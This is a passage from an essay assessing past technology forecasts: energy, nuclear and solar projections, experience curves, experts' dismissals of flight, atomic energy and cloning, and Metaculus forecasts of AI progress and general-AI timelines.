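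The rise in energy prices after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which led Americans to use less energy, is the usual explanation for these overpredictions but can't fully account for them. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, who knew about the embargo, assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000 and still forecast over 60% too much energy use. Craig and colleagues cite later work in which models of this type reach the right total only if the modeller enters prices several times higher than the real ones. The models had no good way to represent technology that improves in response to prices and policy, so the forecasters underpredicted growth in efficiency and overpredicted growth in energy use.

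French planners' 1964 forecast of electricity use shows how such an error builds up. It was 1% too high for 1965, 7% for 1970, 13% for 1975, 16% for 1980 and 35% for 1985. Overstating annual growth by about one and a half percentage points is enough to produce the 1985 error. Forecasters are slow to notice this mistake partly because it is small in any one year.

Two forecasts of American energy use deserve less credit than their accurate totals suggest. The physicist Amory Lovins sketched a "soft path" in the 1970s to show that America could manage with much less energy, and his total for 2000 was almost exact. But his path had energy use falling by then, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year, and renewables supplying about a quarter of it, when they actually supplied 7%. The research institute Resources for the Future got 1980 about right in its 1963 study because use grew faster than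 it expected before 1970 and more slowly afterwards. The California Energy Commission reasoned better. In the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had an air conditioner, so its analysts correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow.

### Nuclear power

The biggest overpredictions were of nuclear capacity. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Goodman and Krymm estimated that the world would have 3,600 GW in 2000, and at most 5,300 GW. They expected this growth because oil had just quadrupled in price. They calculated that nuclear fuel would cost no more than a quarter as much as fuel oil per unit of electricity, so a nuclear plant would recover its extra building cost within three or four years.

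Goodman and Krymm also expected nuclear plants to make up about 40% of all generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of some 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,500 GW, about a tenth of it nuclear. They therefore overestimated total capacity by a factor of about 2.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of four, which together made their forecast of nuclear capacity about ten times too high. By 1980, international estimates of nuclear capacity in 2000 had come down to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, still three to five times too high.

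Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 did not become more accurate as the date approached. Goodman and Krymm list forecasts of 40 GW made in 1962, 95 GW in 1966, 151 GW in 1971 and 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was about 12 GW too low and the 1971 forecast about 100 GW too high. Forecasters in 1971 had just watched utilities order reactors at a record pace and used those orders as a guide to what would be built.

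*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the US Energy Information Administration, explains why no American reactor ordered after 1973 had been finished by 1994. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the mid-1970s, so utilities needed fewer new power plants. Running costs rose, regulators tightened the rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and nobody found a permanent disposal site for the waste.

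Some of these forecasts were also meant to promote a technology. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 projection by the Atomic Energy Commission as designed to sell nuclear plants, and the commission was responsible for developing the industry whose growth it was forecasting. How much of the error this explains is unclear. Global Chance's figures show that French planners also overestimated electricity demand and lowered their forecasts only after the oil shock.

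### Solar power

Solar forecasters underpredicted growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had nearly 3,000 GW by the end of 2025.

Projections of cost were about as bad. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform much climate policy. On average, they projected that costs would fall 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and at least $54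 on the boldest. It actually cost about $20, so the average projection was only a little more accurate than assuming no change in cost.

Part of the reason is how the teams built their models. Without constraints, these models can produce a feedback loop in which cheaper solar leads to more deployment, which lowers costs further, until solar replaces the whole energy system almost immediately. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast solar could grow and setting a floor on its cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such cost floors exist.

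The modellers and the IEA call these figures projections rather than forecasts, meaning that they show what would follow from a stated set of policies. Governments in Germany, China and elsewhere then subsidised solar far more than the scenarios assumed. This is a reasonable defence of the IEA's capacity figures. It is a weaker defence of the cost figures, because the 2,905 projections included scenarios with very aggressive climate policy, and the costs projected in those scenarios were also too high.

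### How an experience curve works

There was a better method available at the time. An *experience curve* (or Wright's law, after the engineer who described it for aircraft in 1936) is the pattern in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means everything that anyone has made so far. If cost was $C_0$ when cumulative production was $x_0$, then at production $x$ it is

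$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-w}$$

The exponent $w$ comes from past data. The fall in cost per doubling, known as the *learning rate*, is $1-2^{-w}$.

Suppose solar panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 GW of them, and the learning rate is 20%, so the exponent $w$ is about 0.32. Panels then cost $0.80 per watt at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and $0.51 at 800 GW. The formula also gives costs between doublings. At 1,000 GW, which is ten times the starting point, the cost per watt is $10^{-0.32}$ of the original, or about $0.48.

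To put a date on any of this, a forecaster also needs to know how fast production will grow. Solar energy output grew by an average of 44% a year over the three decades to 2020. If cumulative production grows that fast, it doubles in under two years, and with a 20% learning rate costs fall by about 11% a year. If it grows by 10% a year, doubling takes over seven years and costs fall by only 3% a year, which is close to the modellers' 2.6%. So a forecaster could have had the right learning rate and still have missed most of the fall in solar costs by expecting too few panels.

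Way and colleagues use a version of the method that gives a range of costs instead of a single path. Researchers had earlier tested it on 50 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, up to twenty years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Across about 6,000 such forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Few other long-range forecasting methods have been tested as thoroughly.

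When Way and colleagues tested the method on past data for solar, wind and batteries, however, they used the actual production of the later years. The tests therefore did not require forecasting production, which the IEA got most wrong. An alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. It was about as accurate in past tests. The two rules give similar forecasts while production grows exponentially, but they diverge once growth slows, because costs then fall more slowly under Wright's law.

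### Experts against trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took probabilistic forecasts that experts had made in earlier years for six energy technologies, and ran such models from past years as well. They compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the actual costs better, and their middle estimates were closer. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is a bad sign because the experts' earlier forecasts had done worse.

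Both the experts and the models expected too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a shift across the energy sector, driven by policy and market changes. If so, the six results are not independent evidence, because the same support for clean energy would have lowered several of these costs together. The same methods might have looked too optimistic in a worse decade for clean energy.

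The models also need data on past costs. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that expert opinion is often the only source available for technologies too new to have a cost history. Those are the technologies long-range forecasters most need help with.

### Why reactors and solar panels parted ways

Solar forecasters had reason not to trust the growth curve, because nuclear power had a similar one in 1975. Goodman and Krymm's figures show world nuclear capacity rising from 7 GW in 1965 to 92 GW in 1975, or about 29% a year. They assumed that growth would slow to about 16% a year, and their forecast was still ten times too high. In 2009 the IEA assumed that solar growth would slow to about 12% a year, but the actual rate up to 2025 was about 35%. Both sets of forecasters sensibly expected a young, fast-growing technology to slow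 down.

Solar costs have fallen more than a thousandfold since the first commercial use in 1958, and by 2009 they had already been falling for decades. Nuclear costs were expected to fall as utilities built more plants. Westinghouse and General Electric were so confident in the technology that they sold early plants at fixed prices, and then absorbed large unexpected costs. Nuclear costs later rose. A forecaster in 1975 could have asked whether reactors had actually been getting cheaper or were only predicted to.

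The common explanation for the difference is that solar panels are *modular*, so factories can make small identical units by the million, while builders assemble a reactor on site over many years. A panel maker can test a change within weeks, but a reactor builder might get a handful of attempts in a career, and regulators may change the design halfway through. Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 fit this explanation, because the trend models projected lower costs than the experts did for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones.

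Modularity alone does not make a technology's costs easy to forecast. Electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, are fairly modular, and Way and colleagues expected their costs to fall as solar's had. But their method forecast past electrolyser costs less accurately than those of solar, wind or batteries, because the data were few and erratic. Hopes for cheap green hydrogen rest partly on that short record. Carbon capture was also a candidate for learning by doing, but its costs have not fallen in fifty years of commercial use.

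The choice of cases also affects how much to trust the method's successes. Way and colleagues write that costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. They chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers partly because these had strong records of improvement, and anyone choosing in 2020 knew which technologies had done well. Gambhir (2021) notes that learning rates may differ between stages of a technology's life, and that material shortages or physical limits on efficiency may stop a fall in cost that has lasted for decades. An experience curve is good evidence about a technology that already has a long measured decline in cost, but much weaker evidence about whether a new technology will have a similar decline.

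Measured trends do not always beat judgment either. The American energy forecasts of the early 1970s extrapolated some of the steadiest trends economists had. Energy use had risen in step with national income for decades. The physicist Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of energy going into electricity had also grown at a constant rate, and he projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share that year was 33%, and the trend he extended would eventually have passed 100%. The trends that failed were in quantities, which depend on what people want, can afford and are allowed to build. Trends in production costs held up better, but only for a limited set of products.

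Policy can push a quantity above or below its forecast. Governments responded to the oil shocks with efficiency standards, and energy use fell short of forecasts. Subsidies introduced in response to climate change helped push solar deployment above forecasts. Some forecasts also help make themselves wrong, since a warning of shortage can lead people to save energy. Craig and colleagues found that forecasters' most consistent fault, besides forecasting too high, was understating their uncertainty.

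### Solar forecasts since 2025

The most recent solar forecasts were too high for 2026. In October 2025 the IEA expected additions of nearly 600 GW that year and a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its forecast for 2025 was a little low, as its latest count is 634 GW. But it now expects additions to fall 14% to 547 GW in 2026, the first decline in more than a decade, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The research company BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 GW in August of that year to 556 GW by the end of November.

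The cause was a policy change in China, which had installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Since a reform that year, Chinese solar and wind producers have had to sell their power on the open market, at far lower prices than before. BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less in 2026 than in 2025. The industry association SolarPower Europe had expected a 24% drop, and it cut its forecast of world capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). These errors of 10% or 20% are far smaller than the old ones, and counts of new capacity differ by nearly as much. The IEA's first figure for 2025 was 605 GW and SolarPower Europe's was 664 GW.

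For 2030, the IEA forecasts 632 GW of new solar and BloombergNEF 658 GW, both close to the 2025 level. Earlier IEA outlooks also projected flat additions and proved much too low, but there are better reasons for a flat forecast now. BloombergNEF says several large markets are reaching saturation, with grid operators switching solar plants off for more hours and the plants earning lower prices for the power they do sell. This is the same kind of argument that the Californian analysts made about air conditioners, and unlike the cost floors in models, it is based on evidence about the market itself.

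## Developments that experts dismissed or failed to foresee

Solar forecasters underestimated a technology that already worked. In some better-known cases, an expert doubted that a technology was possible at all, and somebody built it soon afterwards. Yudkowsky used three such cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that expert doubt is weak evidence that a technology is far away. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same three in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Neither of them used the last case in the table, which comes from biology.

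| Who | Claim | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, aeroplane builder | People would not fly for fifty years | 1901 | He and his brother Orville flew on 17 December 1903 |
| Ernest Rutherford, discoverer of the atomic nucleus | Looking to atoms as a source of power was "moonshine" | 11 September 1933 | The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in December 1951 |
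| Enrico Fermi, physicist | A 10% chance that splitting uranium would allow a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others | About the end of January 1939 | Fermi's own reactor did it on 2 December 1942 |
| James McGrath and Davor Solter, embryologists | Cloning mammals by simply moving a cell's nucleus into an egg is "biologically impossible" | December 1984 | Steen Willadsen reported lambs cloned from embryo cells in 1986, and Dolly, cloned from an adult sheep, was born in July 1996 |

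### Where the claims come from

When Wilbur Wright accepted a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. In the text given by Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he adds that the shock had put him off predicting ever since. In another account, he remembered saying that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. He was 34 in 1901, so the two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time repeats that version. Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing season with a glider that produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated. They then tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel and had a glider that flew well by late 1902, so the forecast was out of date within about a year.

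Newspapers printed stronger denials. *The Washington Post* wrote on December 24, 1897 that "It is a fact that man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. IFLScience reports that 69 days before the Wrights flew, another large American newspaper predicted that flying machines were one to ten million years away. These errors are weak evidence about experts because journalists made them.

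Ernest Rutherford discussed atomic energy in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* five days later, calls hopes of getting power from transmuted atoms "the merest moonshine". Whether he was wrong depends on which account of the speech is accurate. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, which was plainly wrong. But Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he limited the claim to the means and knowledge of the time. That claim was right because nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until December 1938. The article adds that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

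The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he realised that an element that absorbs one neutron and gives off two could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of such an element, and his first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published a wrong mass for helium. The colleagues he approached showed no enthusiasm. On 21 December 1938 Szilard, the one physicist who had taken chain reactions seriously for the previous five years, wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea because he couldn't make it work. About two weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, which turned out to be the element he needed.

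The Fermi story also comes from Szilard, who recorded it on tape around 1960. Fermi first responded to the idea with "Nuts!", then called it a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi had already raised the possibility himself at a meeting in Washington, and he soon set up an experiment to test it. By March, little more than a month after he gave his estimate, both his experiment and Szilard's had confirmed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

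McGrath and Solter's claim that mammals could not be cloned by simple nuclear transfer is the clearest of the four examples, because they were leading specialists in the technique and published the claim in *Science*. They had moved nuclei from mouse embryos into fertilised eggs, which then failed to develop. They generalised from one species and one method to all mammals, but Willadsen later succeeded using sheep and unfertilised eggs.

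### Why expert doubt might mean little

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, argues that people say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and that they cannot see how to do it whether it is fifty years away or two. He does not claim that things always arrive soon after an expert says this. He adds that the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, so the difficulty everyone else feels is a poor guide to the date. Ord, more cautiously, thinks an eminent scientist's denial is a reason to doubt a technology, but that we should not bet our lives on the denial.

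Muehlhauser noticed that scientists would agree that the future is very hard to predict and then state confidently that some technology was more than fifty years away. He calls this *overconfident pessimism*. Someone who knows little about how hard a technology is to develop should allow for it arriving either early or late. Muehlhauser suspects that a confident "not soon" escapes criticism because it sounds like ordinary scientific caution, although it is as bold a forecast as a confident "soon".

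Bayes' rule shows what this argument needs. Suppose someone gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then an expert calls it decades away. If experts say that about 90% of the technologies that really are more than ten years off, and about 70% of those that are closer, the odds become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.19$$

which is a probability of about 16%. The expert's opinion has hardly changed anything. But if experts say it about only 10% of the closer technologies, the probability falls from 20% to about 3%. The dispute is therefore about how often experts dismiss things that are about to happen, and a handful of examples shows only that it happens sometimes.

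Yudkowsky also describes a panel at an AI conference where most members agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50–60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%. Only one other panellist offered a forecast. Models reached about 90% in mid-2019, apparently just after the two years ran out, so the first forecast seems to have held.

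### Aird's reply

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepts most of Yudkowsky and Ord's conclusions but argues that their cases support them less well than they suggest. Aird says Rutherford's forecast was partly self-defeating, because his confident dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. One commenter replied that this makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen such an effect. Aird's objection is also weak because Szilard's idea produced no results until German chemists discovered fission, and they were not responding to Rutherford.

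Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the speech is not evidence that experts forecast badly. Ord correctly replies that the public still could not have trusted the speech, which matters most to people who have only public statements to go on.

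Aird points out that Fermi's 10% may have been a sensible estimate, and only a larger and fairly chosen set of his forecasts could show whether he was too pessimistic. The phrase "remote possibility" clearly failed, because most people would take it to mean much less than 10%. One commenter said that learning about the 10% changed how they saw the incident, but another thought the distinction made little practical difference, because a badly worded forecast misleads its audience as much as a wrong one. The remedies differ, however, because asking for a number, as Rabi did, fixes bad wording but not bad judgment.

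The evidence for Wright's remark is his own recollection, seven years later, of something he said in private. He may have invented it to make the achievement sound more remarkable, misremembered it, or been venting frustration. His two similar accounts make invention less likely, but they do not show that he meant the remark as a forecast. Aird also spot-checked a popular list of eminent people who called flight impossible. The first quotation seemed genuine, but he could trace the last only to inspirational pages that gave no source.

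Yudkowsky uses the bombing of Hiroshima to show how completely a technology can surprise the world. Aird replies that the United States had hidden the project, even from most of the people working on it. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. The British, German and Soviet governments had programmes of their own, so fewer people were surprised than Yudkowsky's example implies. Aird contrasted this secrecy with AI research, which was fairly open in 2020. Leading companies now keep their strongest models unreleased, which weakens the contrast.

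His most important objection is that somebody who looks for experts' mistakes will find some, whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. If experts had made 1,000 confident denials and 99% were correct, ten would still have failed, enough to fill an essay. All of these denials concern technologies that now exist, so they all look foolish, and hardly anyone collects denials that turned out to be right. The cloning case is well documented but has the same selection problem. One commenter argued that selected examples still set a minimum, because if aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important inventions, at least 2% of important inventions take nearly everyone by surprise.

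Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations offers a rough check on dismissals that does not depend on selecting cases where experts were wrong. By Albright's grades, a sceptic who in 1967 denied that any of them would arrive by 2000 would have been right about 55 and wrong about 45. Real experts are more selective, and they probably deny less likely things most firmly. Still, the list suggests that blanket denial is unreliable even when forecasters badly overpredict change.

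Ord's cautious claim that an expert's denial does not make a technology safe to ignore therefore holds up. Yudkowsky's stronger claim is plausible for inventions that depend on an insight nobody has had yet, as Rutherford's and Szilard's experience suggests, but much less plausible where engineers have a plan or a steady trend to follow. In 1964, for example, people correctly expected a moon landing within a few years.

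### Developments that nobody listed

Experts who dismiss a development have at least considered it, but one they failed to foresee never appears on their list of predictions. The studies that graded Kahn and Wiener, the three science fiction writers and the military forecasters therefore could not count missed developments, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledged in their own study.

Developments that forecasters miss can greatly affect whether a forecast overpredicted change. Suppose a panel in 1990 lists ten developments for 2010 and gives each a 60% chance. Four of them happen, and so do six equally important developments that the panel did not list.

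| | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 6 | 4 |
| Not on the list | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

The panel overpredicted by 20 percentage points on its own list but underpredicted change as a whole, expecting six developments when ten occurred. If it had been certain of all ten items on its list, it would have overpredicted by 60 points on the list but predicted the right total, because the six developments it omitted would have offset the six listed items that did not occur.

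The zero in the table is a little unfair to the panel, which never said that nothing else would happen. A careful panel could add a line such as "and about five important things we have not thought of", but forecasters hardly ever do. Without such a line, readers can tell that the panel missed six developments, but not whether it expected too little change overall.

To measure how much forecasters missed, historians who had not seen the forecasts could list the most important developments of a period, and researchers could then count how many of them a chosen group of forecasters had predicted. Nobody appears to have done this on a large scale. AI Impacts came closest when it collected cases in which a technology suddenly jumped far ahead of its past trend, such as the first nuclear weapons. But it chose and measured the jumps by comparing them with trends, and a jump can break a trend even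 if many people saw it coming.

Such a study would also have to decide what counts as foreseeing something. In *The World Set Free*, which he wrote in 1913, H. G. Wells described a war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. He foresaw the weapon, though he dated its use eleven years too late. Yet Szilard, who read the book in 1932, regarded it as fiction, and it did not make him wonder whether such things could happen. If researchers count a single novelist's forecast, they will find that somebody foresaw almost everything, but if they require most experts to have agreed, they will find that hardly anybody foresaw anything that depended on a new discovery. They could avoid the worst of this problem by choosing the forecasters before looking at the outcomes, as Arb did with its three writers.

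People can also foresee an invention and miss what it leads to. Today in Science History quotes Orville Wright saying that in 1903 he and his brother could not, even in their wildest imagination, have believed that thousands of aeroplanes would be fighting in the air within fifteen years. If forecasts were scored only on whether the predicted inventions appeared, a forecast of powered flight by 1905 would count as correct even if the forecaster had missed the air war.

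## Metaculus questions about AI

Metaculus questions largely avoid the selection problem with famous predictions like Rutherford's "moonshine," which people remember because it turned out to look foolish. Users write the questions before anyone knows the answers, and the site keeps every forecast. Researchers graded whole sets of its AI questions three times between 2021 and 2023. The sets overlap, and none of them covers much beyond about two years ahead.

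### Fewer developments than forecast

Dillon's 2021 study started from all 259 questions that Metaculus then had on AI. He used one community prediction per question, taken a quarter of the way through the time the question was open, to avoid the last days, when the answer is often obvious.

Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would occur by a certain date. The median forecasts added up to 17.5 developments, but 11 occurred, a bias of +16 percentage points. This is a large bias for questions with a median horizon of 77 days, since Metaculus forecasts as a whole show almost no bias at horizons under a year. If the median forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments. More cautious forecasts were closer. Those at the 25th percentile, which three-quarters of users exceeded, added up to 13.7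 developments, which would have made the chance of 11 or fewer one in four.

The community's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if its probabilities had been right, even though fewer events happened than forecast. When that happens, forecasts below 50% score better than expected and forecasts above 50% score worse, and here the two effects cancelled. A forecast of 29%, the site's usual share of yeses, on all 41 AI questions would have scored slightly better, at about 0.197.

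Dillon considered this weak evidence of overprediction, mainly because a slow year for AI makes many of the questions resolve no. If the average correlation between two questions were only 0.1, the chance of 11 or fewer developments would rise from 2.5% to roughly one in six.

Some of the misses also had little to do with how good AI was. In one case nobody seemed to have attempted the task, and in another somebody met the technical target but did not submit the result to a journal, which the question required. The set was incomplete, too. A user who had written many of the unresolved AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to forty overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later. People tend to notice when a development has happened, so the answer to many of these questions was probably no, and the bias may have been larger than Dillon's count showed.

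On 16 resolved questions about quantities, AI moved faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. The forecasts were badly overconfident, however. About half of the true values should have fallen in the middle half of the forecast range, but only two did. Well-calibrated forecasts on 16 independent questions would do this badly about once in 500 tries. Both of the values that fell in the middle half were the number of papers on a topic in a given year, which a forecaster can mostly predict by extending the trend.

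The date questions also showed slight overprediction once Dillon allowed for early arrivals, even though five of the seven that had resolved did so before the community's 25th percentile.

### Benchmarks against everything else

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and 111 questions about AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The answers were quantities, so each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values, and Prieto looked at where the true value fell in that distribution.

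If forecasters gave a 90% chance that the best score on a test would be below 75, and it was 75, the true value is at the 90th percentile of their forecast. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these percentiles are spread evenly, with a tenth of the true values below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th. The true values cluster at high percentiles if forecasters expect too little progress, and at low ones if they expect too much. Prieto reversed the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant progress was faster than expected.

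Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough that a standard statistical test found no bias. The test measures the largest gap between the actual spread and an even one, and with 69 questions that gap must reach about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a bias that put 60% of the true values below the forecasters' medians.

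The overall result also combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected too little progress on *benchmarks*, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers in particular subfields. Their economic forecasts, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. The finding of no bias therefore depends on the tournament's mix of questions, and a tournament of only benchmark questions would have shown underprediction.

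The benchmark result matters most for forecasts of AI ability. One computing question was about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that, as Prieto points out, mostly run scientific simulations and often have little to do with AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on when conference deadlines fall than on how fast a subfield is growing. Prieto also noted that most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so these forecasters had seen little of the period since.

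Forecasts were equally accurate on questions that resolved within a year of closing and on those that took about two years. The tournament's longest questions, with horizons of more than six years, were still open, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate forecasts are a decade ahead.

Like Dillon, Prieto found that forecasters were overconfident when they were wrong. When a forecast was too high, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70 on a scale where higher is better and spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. About three in ten of the tournament's forecasts scored below zero. Prieto suggested that the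 questions may have been harder or drawn less effort, despite the prizes.

Forecasters in an earlier tournament, held in late 2019 and early 2020, did better, averaging 1.77 with no sign of bias on 34 resolved questions. They were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Some of Dillon's questions probably came from this tournament, but Prieto graded the forecasts standing when each question closed, while Dillon graded much earlier ones. Forecasters correct some of their errors in between, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

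### Better than chance

In early 2023 another analysis put the community's Brier score on AI questions at 0.237 and described the forecasts as close to random, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied with its own review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities, which it described as a much fuller set. In that review the community scored 0.207. The site's other aggregate, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

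The reply is partly right. On average, someone who picked probabilities at random would score 0.33, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true chance lay between 30% and 70%. In simulations, even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. A middling score can therefore mean that the questions were hard. But the same simulation shows that 64 questions are too few to prove much, and Metaculus did not claim that its community was well calibrated.

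However, the comparison with 50% overstates the community's skill. Most questions of the form "will X happen?" resolve no, and a forecaster who relied only on that fact would have matched the community on Dillon's 41 questions, many of which were probably among the 64. The site's 0.182 is more convincing evidence of skill.

For questions about quantities, Metaculus used a score that works like the Brier score averaged over every question of the form "will the value be at most x?". The community scored 0.096, comfortably better than the 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the range. But question writers set the range, and a very wide one makes the even spread easy to beat. In a reply to a reader, one of the review's authors conceded that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. The review did not test whether forecasters expected too much change, and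 noted that too few questions had resolved since Dillon's study to revisit his conclusion.

### Questions that have come true since 2024

No comparable count seems to exist for the AI questions that have resolved since 2023. The later evidence consists of forecasts on individual questions, the most striking of which underestimated the pace of change.

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), the user qumeric asked when AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. In late 2024, the median Metaculus forecast was February 2026, with a 25% chance of a win before late March 2025. The question resolved on 3 February 2025.

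Forecasters made a much larger error on a question about the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, and six were still unsolved in November 2025. The median date on Metaculus for the next solution was then September 2031, almost six years away, and forecasters gave only a 25% chance of one before October 2028. Ten months after that forecast, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

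Both of these questions are biased evidence because they cover events that came earlier than forecast. Questions whose forecasts predicted change too soon are still open. The site's long-range forecasts are even harder to judge. For example, a group of 21 forecasters predicted that P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, would be solved in 2072.

The fair way to grade these forecasts is to check, as Dillon does, what chance the community had given each event of happening by now. That chance was under 25% for the olympiad medal and must have been much lower for the Millennium problem. Events given such low chances should rarely happen, but nobody has counted the similar questions on which nothing happened. One of them is *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa. The community gave a 1% chance that an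 AI would do so by July 2025, and none did. Metaculus users were not alone in being too slow on the longer dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared other groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that they were too slow as well.

### The date for general AI

Two of the most popular questions on Metaculus are about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. *When will the first general AI system be devised* adds stricter requirements, including assembling a complicated model car from instructions. The table gives the community's median date for each question at different times.

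| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Around 2050 | Not yet asked |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 or July 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | – |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The first two dates for weakly general AI come from the news site The Decoder. The 2023 forecast was too early, since it gave even odds by January 2026 and the question was still open in mid-2026. One missed date at even odds is weak evidence of bias, and the question's wording may partly explain the miss, because a developer has little reason to build one system that does all of these particular things. The 2020 forecast looks far worse. If weakly general AI arrives when forecasters now expect it, the 2020 forecast will have been more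 than twenty years too late, compared with less than two years too early for the 2023 forecast.

Forecasters who use their information well cannot predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would revise at once. Between 2020 and 2023 the forecast date for the weaker question moved about 25 years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed expert forecasts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. A single large surprise, such as ChatGPT, could explain much of that without anyone having reasoned badly, but judged by the forecasters' later estimates, the original forecasts underpredicted change.

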